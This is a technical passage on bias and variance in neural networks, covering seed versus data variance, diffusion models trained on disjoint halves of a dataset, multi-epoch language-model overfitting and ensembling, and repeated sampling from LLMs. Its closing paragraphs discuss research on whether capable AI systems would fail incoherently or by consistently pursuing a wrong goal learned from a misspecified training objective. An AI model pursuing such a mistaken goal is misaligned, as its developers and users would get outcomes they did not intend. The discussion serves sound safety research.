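Changing only the seed can miss a much larger share of the variance in other models. Neal and colleagues found that sampling caused most of the variance in wide networks with one hidden layer, so changing only the seed would have missed most of it. The two results may differ partly because Jiang and colleagues compared predicted classes, while Neal and colleagues compared numerical outputs. Whether a new seed flips the predicted class depends on how close the network's output is to the boundary between classes after training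 on a given sample, and this adds to the interaction between seed and sample. Linear classifiers are the extreme case, as Jordan found almost no difference between runs of a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, although a new training sample would change its predictions.

In an experiment by Jordan, removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered the networks' average accuracy to about 87.5%. Combining the networks trained without augmentation raised accuracy to 91.2%, but combining those trained on fewer images raised it only to 89.8%, because they had more errors in common. Some of these shared errors may come from the particular images that remained, and others from having so few, but retraining with new seeds can't separate the two causes.

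A large seed variance is not by itself overfitting. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of two of their ResNets, accuracy rose by 1.8 points. If two networks both classify every training image correctly, their average does too, so averaging can reduce error without fitting the sample any less closely. Yang and colleagues' theorem on unlimited data gives an even clearer case, because all the variance comes from the seed and none from the sample.

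Overfitting can still show up as disagreement between networks. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a wide residual network to distinguish animals from objects, after relabelling 30% of the cats in its training sample as objects. Once the network had fitted every label, it classified about 30% of the cats in the test set as objects and other animals much as before. In a related experiment, a network learned more of the wrong labels as training continued and made the same errors on test images. Stopping earlier would have avoided much of this error.

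If each network independently classified a random 30% of the test cats as objects, two networks would disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the cats. Unstable training on correct labels could produce the same disagreement rate. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by stopping training earlier and measuring the test error again, but not by adding more seeds.

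## Image generators trained on separate halves of a dataset

In image generation, an experiment that changes only the seed can miss almost all of the variance, because two generators that have memorised the same photographs will both reproduce them. Several groups have therefore trained pairs of generators on sets of images that don't overlap.

### How a diffusion model generates images

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to photographs, at many levels from barely visible to overwhelming. A network called the denoiser learns to recover the originals by minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the original photographs. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a small step towards the denoiser's prediction until a clean picture remains.

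The ideal prediction for a noisy image is the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. The training data contain only finitely many clean images, x₁, …, xₙ. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) gives the denoiser that minimises the training objective. Its output is a weighted average of these images, and the weight on xᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where y is the noisy image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

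Suppose an image is a single pixel and the training set has two images, with brightness 0 and 10. Given a noisy value of 4, a denoiser that fits the training set perfectly predicts 4.75 if the noise has standard deviation σ = 10 and 0.0005 if σ = 1. As the noise shrinks, the prediction approaches the nearest training image, so repeated denoising ends at a training image. Vastola (2025) likewise notes in *Generalization Through Variance* that sampling with a perfect fit only reproduces training examples. A diffusion model can therefore produce new images only if its denoiser differs from the perfect fit.

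### Two models with no training images in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Before training, they removed near-duplicates, which could have made two models agree because both had seen the same picture. They then started both models from the same noise and compared the resulting images.

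| Images per model | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of each model's own training images |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with distortions in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical for the two models, and unlike their training images |

The measure of likeness was cosine similarity, the inner product of two images divided by the product of their lengths. As the subsets grew, the similarity between the two models' outputs rose towards 1, while the similarity between a generated image and the closest image in its model's training set fell. The pattern was the same for photographs of bedrooms, except that models trained on 100 bedrooms stitched together patches of different training images. Models with a second architecture, which had about a tenth of the parameters, converged to similar outputs when each was trained on 20,000 smaller bedroom images.

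Comparing generators trained on separate halves of a dataset directly tests variance over training samples, because half the average squared difference between the outputs of two independently trained models equals the variance. If two image vectors have the same length, half their squared difference is the squared length times one minus their cosine similarity, so a similarity near 1 means a variance near zero. The test doesn't require knowing the true distribution of faces. It also avoids the overlap between samples that makes bootstrap estimates too low. The comparison includes V_D + V_DR whether or not the two networks shared a seed.

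Agreement between models trained on the same images is harder to interpret. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reported that different diffusion models map the same starting noise to nearly the same image, and that what they learn depends on the size of the training set. But a training set has only one perfect fit, so networks that have memorised it will also agree. Such networks would have a seed variance close to zero but a large data variance.

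Kadkhodaie and colleagues also compared training and test error. With one training image, the denoiser did well on that image and badly on new ones. As the training subset grew, training error rose and test error fell, until with 100,000 images the two matched at every noise level. The researchers rightly regard the matching samples as stronger evidence of generalisation than the matching errors, since equal errors don't imply equal predictions.

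The two models' agreement was imperfect even at 100,000 images. In one case, they started from the same noise and followed similar paths for about half of the generation process, then produced different faces.

### Disagreement at low noise

Sampling stopped once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the generated images could not show how the denoisers behave below that level. Pavlova and Wei (2025) tested this range in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*. They replicated the main result with two models trained on 100,000 faces each, then added a chosen amount of noise to real photographs and compared the directions in which the two models moved the noisy images.

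The directions had a high cosine similarity at a noise level of 1.0, but a similarity of only about 0.55 at 0.001. For models trained on 1,000 images or fewer, the similarity fell towards 0 at low noise. The final outputs of the two large-sample models still looked alike, so the disagreement concerned detail that people would hardly notice. The disagreement matters more for the probability distribution the models learned. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give an upper bound on that distribution's error in which excess denoising error at noise level σ is weighted in proportion to 1/σ³, so a given excess counts a million times as much at a noise level of 0.01 as at 1.

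Pavlova and Wei also found that, below a noise level of about 0.05, a model trained on 100,000 faces moved images further from the clean originals, about equally for training and test images. There was hardly any gap between training and test images in the range where the two models disagreed most, so this is an example of variance without a gap. However, the disagreement may not come from the training images. Training two models on the same faces with different seeds would show how much of it the seed alone can cause.

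### Where models disagree, and how fast the disagreement shrinks

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement to the mean and covariance of the training images. They trained two kinds of network on separate sets of 30,000 faces and compared them with a linear denoiser, which depends only on these two statistics. The two sets had nearly the same mean and covariance, so their linear denoisers gave nearly identical images. The networks' images looked similar to the linear denoisers' images.

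The covariance describes how much images vary in each direction, where a direction is a pattern of pixels such as a change in overall brightness. If images vary with variance λ in some direction and the noise has variance 1, the linear denoiser multiplies a noisy image's deviation from the mean in that direction by λ/(λ + 1). Suppose that two training sets give estimates of λ that differ by 20%:

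| Estimates of λ | Multipliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 120 | 0.990 and 0.992 | 0.002 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.500 and 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 and 0.012 | 0.010 and 0.012 | 0.002 |

The denoiser keeps nearly all of a strong pattern and removes nearly all of a weak one, so the exact estimate matters most when λ is close to the noise variance. Linear denoisers trained on different faces therefore disagree about the broad shape of the face at high noise and about fine detail at low noise. (With a small sample, λ has to be close to an effective noise variance that is larger than the real one.)

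In large samples, the variance of the linear denoiser falls as 1/n, so training on ten times as many images cuts the squared difference between two denoisers to a tenth. Differences in fine detail between the generated images start to shrink at larger sample sizes than differences in broad features.

Wang and colleagues then trained networks on pairs of subsets with 300 to 30,000 images each. Networks trained on 1,000 images or fewer largely reproduced their training images. With 3,000 images or more, the generated faces were no closer to the network's own training set than to the other subset. As the subsets grew further, disagreement between the two networks fell mainly in broad features, while in finer features it stayed the same or increased.

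The linear theory explains only part of what the networks do. Across 1,000 starting noises, the rank correlation between predicted and observed disagreement was 0.33, and the networks disagreed by much more than the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues also deliberately split the data so that the two halves had different means or variances. Networks trained on these halves produced much less similar images, which is better evidence that the shared statistics matter.

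### Why a perfect fit does harm

In some of the solvable regression models, a large model could fit every noisy label with little harm to its predictions. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, proved that diffusion models can't do this at realistic sample sizes. A low training loss requires a denoiser close to the one that fits the training images perfectly, while a low test loss requires one close to the ideal denoiser for the whole population. No denoiser can be close to both if the two are far apart. Similarly, the squared distances from any number to 0 and to 10 add up to at least 50, which is half the squared distance between 0 and 10. The simplest bound in the paper has this form. The two denoisers come close together only if the number of training images grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

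Label noise is not the cause, even though the training target is wrong. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) showed that, measured against the perfect fit, the noise remaining in the target is exponentially small in the dimension.

Memorisation of this kind raises bias as well as variance. Suppose again that an image is one pixel whose brightness is normally distributed across the population with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the added noise has variance 0.25. A model that fits a single training image perfectly returns that image whatever the input.

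| Denoiser | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Perfect fit to one image | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.0 |

The mean prediction is 0 for every input, because the memorised images average out, whereas the ideal prediction is 0.8 times the noisy value. Averaging predictions over many training samples would remove the variance but leave an error of 1.0, five times the minimum.

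In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) measured how bias and variance change with model size. They made m fixed noisy copies of each of n training images. In a random-feature model of width p, the test loss falls until p is about n, rises to a peak at p = nm, and then falls to a plateau above its earlier minimum. The squared bias falls at first, starts to rise before the test loss peaks, and stays high. The variance peaks and then declines, though not to zero.

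They also trained ten U-Nets, the usual type of denoising network, on disjoint sets of 2,048 faces with four noisy copies of each. Variance again fell after the peak, and bias again rose with size, but bias then peaked too, and both levelled off above zero. How the bias changes with size is more informative than its exact values, because the ideal denoiser for faces is unknown and the measured bias includes the noise. The rise is still striking, since bias mostly fell with width in the image classifiers. It occurs because larger U-Nets come closer to the perfect fit, which is biased, and not because they are less able to represent the ideal denoiser.

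With one noisy copy per image, the random-feature model behaves like ordinary regression, where the second descent can end below the first minimum. Overfitting already causes harm with two copies. In practice, a network sees each image with about 2,000 different draws of noise, so the peak occurs at enormous model sizes and real models are on the rising part of the curve. Farghly and colleagues' analysis averages over unlimited draws of noise, which explains why they found a U-shaped test loss with no second descent.

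The gap between test and training loss starts to grow as the test loss starts to rise. Beyond the peak, the training loss is close to zero, so the gap nearly equals the test loss and falls with it. But Urfin and colleagues also measured the loss on training images with fresh noise, and this loss became very small in the largest models. Those models were closer to reproducing their training images than the models at the peak, even though their gap was smaller.

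The gap also depends on the noise level. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found in *Beyond Sample Copying* that it opens at intermediate noise as training continues. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) also found that memorisation is most likely at intermediate noise, but warns that the gap does not measure memorisation directly.

When Urfin and colleagues stopped training each U-Net at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and larger networks did better throughout. The fully trained networks were therefore overfitting by the direct check described earlier. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) identified an early training time at which a model starts to generate good new images and a later one at which it starts to memorise. The later time grows in proportion to the number of training images, so a larger training set leaves a longer period in which to stop between the two.

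Model size may also help explain why the two halves of CelebA gave such similar models. In the random-feature model, the test loss starts to rise when there are about as many trained parameters as pixel values in the training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' U-Net had 7.6 million parameters, and it was passing from memorisation to generalisation at 1,000 training images, which contain 6.4 million pixel values at 6,400 per image. The match may be a coincidence, because Urfin and colleagues don't expect such counts to hold for U-Nets in general. Still, a much larger network trained for long enough might memorise 100,000 images, which contain 640 million values, and disagree with a network trained on the other half.

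### Agreement through shared bias

A generator that ignored its training images and always produced the same grey square would pass the two-halves test perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance and state that this does not determine the bias. Niedoba and colleagues point out that a network can generalise only by learning a biased approximation of the perfect fit to its training images. That bias does not necessarily bring the network closer to the true distribution.

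Kadkhodaie and colleagues checked this on artificial images for which they knew how well an ideal denoiser would do. On images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, their networks were close to optimal. On images of a single disk that varied only in position, size and brightness, the networks left in noise that an ideal denoiser would have removed, and their shortfall relative to the ideal grew as the noise level dropped.

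The researchers also shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random order for every face. An ideal denoiser would do as well on these images as on ordinary faces, because it could undo the shuffle, remove the noise and shuffle the pixels again. But the network trained on shuffled faces did far worse than one trained on ordinary faces. Its architecture suits images in which neighbouring pixels are related, so a second network trained on other shuffled faces would do badly for the same reason.

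In a simpler setting, Pavlova and Wei trained three types of diffusion model on 100,000 points from a spiral in the plane. All three made the same error, moving noisy points straight towards the centre instead of following the curve.

Two halves of equal size also share any bias that comes from having too few images. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 3,000 faces produced smooth faces that resembled the average face. Their linear theory predicts this, because a denoiser trained on few images removes too much of the weak patterns, as if they were noise. Wang and colleagues detected this bias by comparing the variation among generated faces with the variation among real ones, and it had disappeared by the time the training set reached about 30,000 images.

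## Language models: repeated training text and repeated sampling

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers have usually had enough text to train a model on each passage only about once, and this leaves little or no gap between training and test loss. A gap can open when a model trains on the same text for many epochs (complete passes). In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) expect developers to run short of fresh text, because the computing power used for training grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

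### Overfitting 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues trained language models on 200 million tokens of web text and measured their cross-entropy loss, in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token, on 4 million held-out tokens. Most of their models had 300 million parameters, compared with the 10 million implied by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

With the standard amount of weight decay, more epochs lowered the held-out loss at first and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. This is overfitting by the direct check used earlier, since stopping sooner would have given a lower held-out loss. Increasing model size also stopped helping. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. That difference may not be due to size alone, because the larger model had 16 layers and the smaller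 one 24. But when every model trained for four epochs, the training loss fell as size increased, while the held-out loss rose.

Much stronger weight decay changed this. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, for the two largest. With weight decay, step size and number of epochs tuned together for each model size, held-out loss fell with each increase in size, as some regression theory predicts for a well-chosen penalty. Not all of the improvement can be attributed to reduced overfitting, because the tuned 300-million-parameter model also made 16 passes through the text instead of 8 and used a larger step size.

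Kim and colleagues summarised the tuned results with a fitted curve:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. According to the fit, no single model trained this way on these 200 million tokens would get below 3.43, however large it was. The best loss with ordinary weight decay was about 3.75.

### The loss that averaging over seeds removes

They then trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same tokens, each with different initial weights and a different data order, and averaged their logits. The gap between the loss and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of models. The next table gives the estimated limits for different ways of using unlimited computing power on the same text.

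| What grows without limit | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with training retuned for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Both the number and the size of the models | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three models, with 900 million parameters in total, already had a lower loss than the limit for a single model.

Averaging the logits of an infinite ensemble lowers the expected loss by exactly the variance over seeds for the sample it was trained on, so these figures allow a rough calculation of that variance. Kim and colleagues don't make this calculation. At N = 0.3, the fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.60 for one model, and subtracting the ensemble's limit of 3.34 leaves 0.26 nats per token. The measured loss of the best single model of this size was 3.57, which gives 0.23. The measured loss is better to use because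 the fitted curve needn't pass through every point and its numerator has only one significant digit.

In the earlier notation, this 0.23 estimates the cross-entropy form of V_R + V_DR. The predicted loss for an ensemble of three models is then about 3.34 + 0.23/3 = 3.42, just below 3.43, as Kim and colleagues found. They warn that all their limits are rough estimates. Refitting the curve for single models with other seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.09 difference between 3.43 and 3.34.

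The variance is this large even though the loss varies little from run to run. Five models that differed only in their seeds had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Like the image classifiers that Jordan retrained, they were almost equally good on average but made different predictions. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly the same spread and most of the benefit of ensembling, which also fits the image experiments.

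### Members that overfit more make a better ensemble

The best settings for an ensemble differed from the best settings for a single model. At this size, the ensemble did better when each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. Kim and colleagues report the loss for one member trained this way in an experiment on another question, so the two settings can be compared.

| Training of each model | One model | Infinite ensemble | Removed by averaging |
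|---|---|---|---|
| 16 epochs, weight decay 1.6 | 3.57 | 3.34 | 0.23 |
| 32 epochs, weight decay 0.8 | 3.71 | 3.27 | 0.44 |

The last column is again a calculation, but it agrees well with a separate measurement. An ensemble of eight members should have a loss of 3.27 + 0.44/8 = 3.33, and its measured loss was 3.32.

Training longer with a weaker penalty raised the loss of a single model by 0.14, because the variance over seeds rose by 0.21 while the part of the loss that the models have in common fell by 0.07. This setting is therefore overfitted for someone who uses one model, but preferable for someone who can average many. Kim and colleagues suggest that models trained this way may learn different views of the data. They draw on a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which several features can each classify most examples, but a single network tends to learn only one of them.

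A single network can also keep most of the ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues generated text with the eight models and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained on the corpus alone. A network of this size can therefore represent a better predictor than ordinary training finds. Averaging over seeds may not fully explain the improvement, because text generated by just one model lowered a new model's loss to 3.43.

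### How the damage grows with repetition

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained a model with 85 million parameters, without weight decay, on between 10 and 100 million tokens from FineWeb, another collection of web text. The held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, with more epochs for the smaller corpora, and then rose while the training loss kept falling. On 100 million tokens, the best stopping point was 21 epochs for their smallest model and 6 for their largest.

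Averaging the logits of independently trained models reduced the late rise in loss and moved the best stopping point to later epochs. A fit to the results implies that an ensemble of four should train for about 45% more epochs than a single model. An ensemble of four also reached a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide as each member. The wider model has about four times as many parameters as one member, so it needs about as much computing as the ensemble. Across six model sizes, the ensemble's advantage over wider or deeper single models was between 0.12 and 0.20 nats.

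Yang, Miao and Bordelon used the lowest loss that each model reached, so stopping the large models too late doesn't explain the difference. The lack of weight decay may explain some of it. Kim and colleagues tuned their models, which allows a rough comparison. Their fits imply a loss of about 3.40 for four 300-million-parameter models and 3.47 for one 1.4-billion-parameter model, an advantage of only about 0.07. However, the two studies also differ in their text and architectures.

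### A shared part and a removable part

To explain these curves, Yang, Miao and Bordelon split the loss of an ensemble in two. Let C_self be the expected squared error of a single model and C_cross the expected product of two different members' errors. For an ensemble of E models under squared loss,

ensemble loss = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E

This is the earlier result for ensembling in a different notation. Without label noise, the two parts are

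C_cross = squared bias + V_D

C_self − C_cross = V_R + V_DR

The division between the shared and removable parts depends on what the members have in common. If they all read the text in the same order, any consistent effect of that order stays in the shared part, along with the effect of the text itself. Yang, Miao and Bordelon trained 20 language models with a shared order and 20 with separate orders, on 20 million tokens. In both cases, the removable part shrank approximately as 1/E. Over the course of training, it hardly changed during the first 1,000 updates (between six and seven epochs) but had grown about tenfold by epoch 40.

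### Why the removable part grows in the theory

Their theory covers random-feature models, not language models, and each member of an ensemble has its own random features. The case they analyse most fully has noiseless labels, equal numbers of features N and training examples P, and gradient descent with extremely small steps. In this case, late in training, the removable part, C_self, grows in proportion to the square root of the training time, while C_cross stays bounded.

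The earlier toy model with one feature and one training example shows how this can happen. The feature is w = 0.01 at the training input and 1 at a new input, and the true label is 1 at both. The output weight starts at zero, and gradient descent moves it to (1 − exp(−w²τ))/w by time τ. Another member of the ensemble might have w = −0.01.

| Training time | Prediction at training input | New input, w = 0.01 | New input, w = −0.01 | Average |
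|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 63 | −63 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The training prediction improves throughout, while both predictions at the new input get much worse. The average of those two predictions stays at 0, so averaging removes the part of the error that grows.

The square root comes from how often such small features occur. By time τ, training has largely fitted features larger than about 1/√τ. A feature near that size has a weight of about √τ, so it contributes a squared error of about τ. The chance of drawing a feature that small is proportional to 1/√τ, so the average squared error grows as τ/√τ = √τ.

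The growth occurs when the numbers of features and examples are equal, which is where the interaction variance diverges in Adlam and Pennington's analysis. Training longer there acts much like lowering the ridge penalty. If the two numbers differ, the growth eventually stops.

The expected loss can rise without limit even when each model's loss levels off. In the toy model, the prediction for w = 0.01 settles at 100. The average keeps growing because longer training gives rarer, smaller features time to increase the error. Yang, Miao and Bordelon note that the error in their finite model also settles for every ordinary draw of the data and features. The square-root law therefore describes averages over many draws and doesn't predict the loss of a single language model. The paper also leaves open how features and examples correspond to parameters and tokens.

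The shared part can also get worse, within limits. If the true relation depends heavily on directions in which the inputs vary little, C_cross reaches a minimum and then rises towards a finite value, so even an infinite ensemble would overfit a little. Label noise affects both parts. Under some further assumptions, the growth it causes can be removed, but a bounded contribution stays in the shared part.

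### What this says about overfitting

By the direct check, the late rise in the language models' loss is overfitting. Averaging over seeds reduces the rise even though every model in the average has seen the same text. The interaction variance can explain this, because each model fits the repeated text in its own way, and its errors on new text depend on the text and the seed together. The language-model experiments measure only the sum of V_R and V_DR, so they don't show how much of the rise is interaction variance, but the theory and the image experiments both suggest that it is a large share.

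If ensembling reduces the problem, this shows that the models' errors were not all the same, but the problem may still have been related to the training sample.

Most of the avoidable loss with these small corpora is probably in the shared part. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited text, getting limits of 1.89 to 1.96 nats. If these limits are close to the unavoidable loss, about 1.4 of the 3.34 nats left by the first infinite ensemble come from having too little text, six times the 0.23 that averaging removed. This is a long extrapolation from four corpus sizes. Yang, Miao and Bordelon got a limit of 1.25 nats from the corresponding fit on different text.

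The shared part contains both bias and the data variance V_D, and neither study can separate them. The models in each ensemble all trained on the same text, and when Kim and colleagues increased the amount of text, the larger corpora included the smaller ones. Neither study trained models of the same kind on separate samples of equal size, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues did with image generators. So the two papers don't directly measure how much a language model's predictions depend on which 200 million tokens it was trained on.

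The missing experiment would need little extra text, because the 1.6 billion tokens would make eight separate samples of 200 million. An experimenter could train one model on each sample, each with a new seed, and average their logits. If the loss of such an ensemble approached 3.20 (an invented figure) as the number of samples grew, V_D would be about 3.34 − 3.20 = 0.14. This comparison would measure variance, but it would not be a fair test of the two ensembles as training methods, because the one trained on separate samples would have learned from much more text in total.

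### Repeated answers from one trained model

These losses are cross-entropies, which are calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns, so they involve no randomness in its output. When people use a language model, it draws its answer at random from such probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. To decompose the resulting errors, Hägele and colleagues gave one trained model the same question many times and calculated bias and variance over its answers. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers per question. On multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples placed before the question.

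Their main measure is error-incoherence, which is

error-incoherence = (sum of the variance over questions)/(sum of the error over questions)

It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer to a question, right or wrong, and 1 if all of the model's error is variance. For example, suppose two models answer a question, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong answer as 0.

| Model | Chance of a right answer | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
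|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This variance does not measure dependence on the training sample. Suppose that the two models in the table are the same network trained on two different samples of text, each equally likely. Their average answer is 0.7, so the squared bias of the training method is 0.3² = 0.09. The average of the two squared biases in the table is 0.13. The additional 0.04 is the variance between the trained models, since each differs from the average by 0.2. Hägele and colleagues would count it as bias. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time because of an accident in its training text would have no variance by their measure. They state that this differs from the classical use.

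Hägele and colleagues evaluated several models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tests covered science questions, general knowledge, software repairs judged by automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. They found that error-incoherence was higher on questions for which a model wrote longer reasoning before answering, and on repairs for which it took more actions.

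Longer reasoning usually comes with harder questions, so they also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning, while accuracy was similar. This comparison controls for question difficulty but not for what happened during a particular attempt. An early mistake may cause longer reasoning if the model writes more as it tries to recover.

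An experiment by Hägele and colleagues supports this doubt. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget may let models backtrack and correct errors more. Unusually long reasoning is therefore better evidence that something has gone wrong in an attempt than that longer reasoning makes answers less consistent.

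The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As expected, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias didn't change. Averaging an ensemble of trained models follows the same arithmetic, but averaging repeated answers from one model can't reduce V_D, V_R or V_DR, because every answer comes from the same weights.

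### Model size and the meaning of incoherence

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function step by step. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error.

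Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's answers become less random, because it measures variance as a share of error. In the table above, the first model has the higher error-incoherence, but its answers vary less. In an example with only right and wrong answers, error-incoherence is one minus the error rate on the question, so it rises automatically as a model improves. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have less error and more error-incoherence. Still, the variance itself is a better measure of whether larger models behave less predictably. The same arithmetic doesn't explain the comparison of long and short reasoning, where accuracy was about equal.

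The share also depends on how people run the model. If the second model in the table were slightly more likely to be right than wrong, always choosing its most likely answer would remove both the variance and the error. If it were slightly more likely to be wrong, the same rule would turn all of its error into bias. Neither change requires retraining the model.

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable AI systems on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One objection is that varied behaviour can serve a constant goal, as when a chess player chooses different openings but always tries to win. Their measurements partly answer this objection because they compare outcomes. For software repairs, the researchers recorded which tests the finished program passed and ignored how the model had written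 it.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. The study measures every bias as the distance from a known correct answer, and the researchers believe that training did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing on these tasks. A model's consistent wrong goal would show mainly on tasks where training had rewarded something other than what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues accept that bias could come to make up most of the error on such tasks, because a more capable model would vary less and follow its training objective more closely, but the objective would still be wrong.
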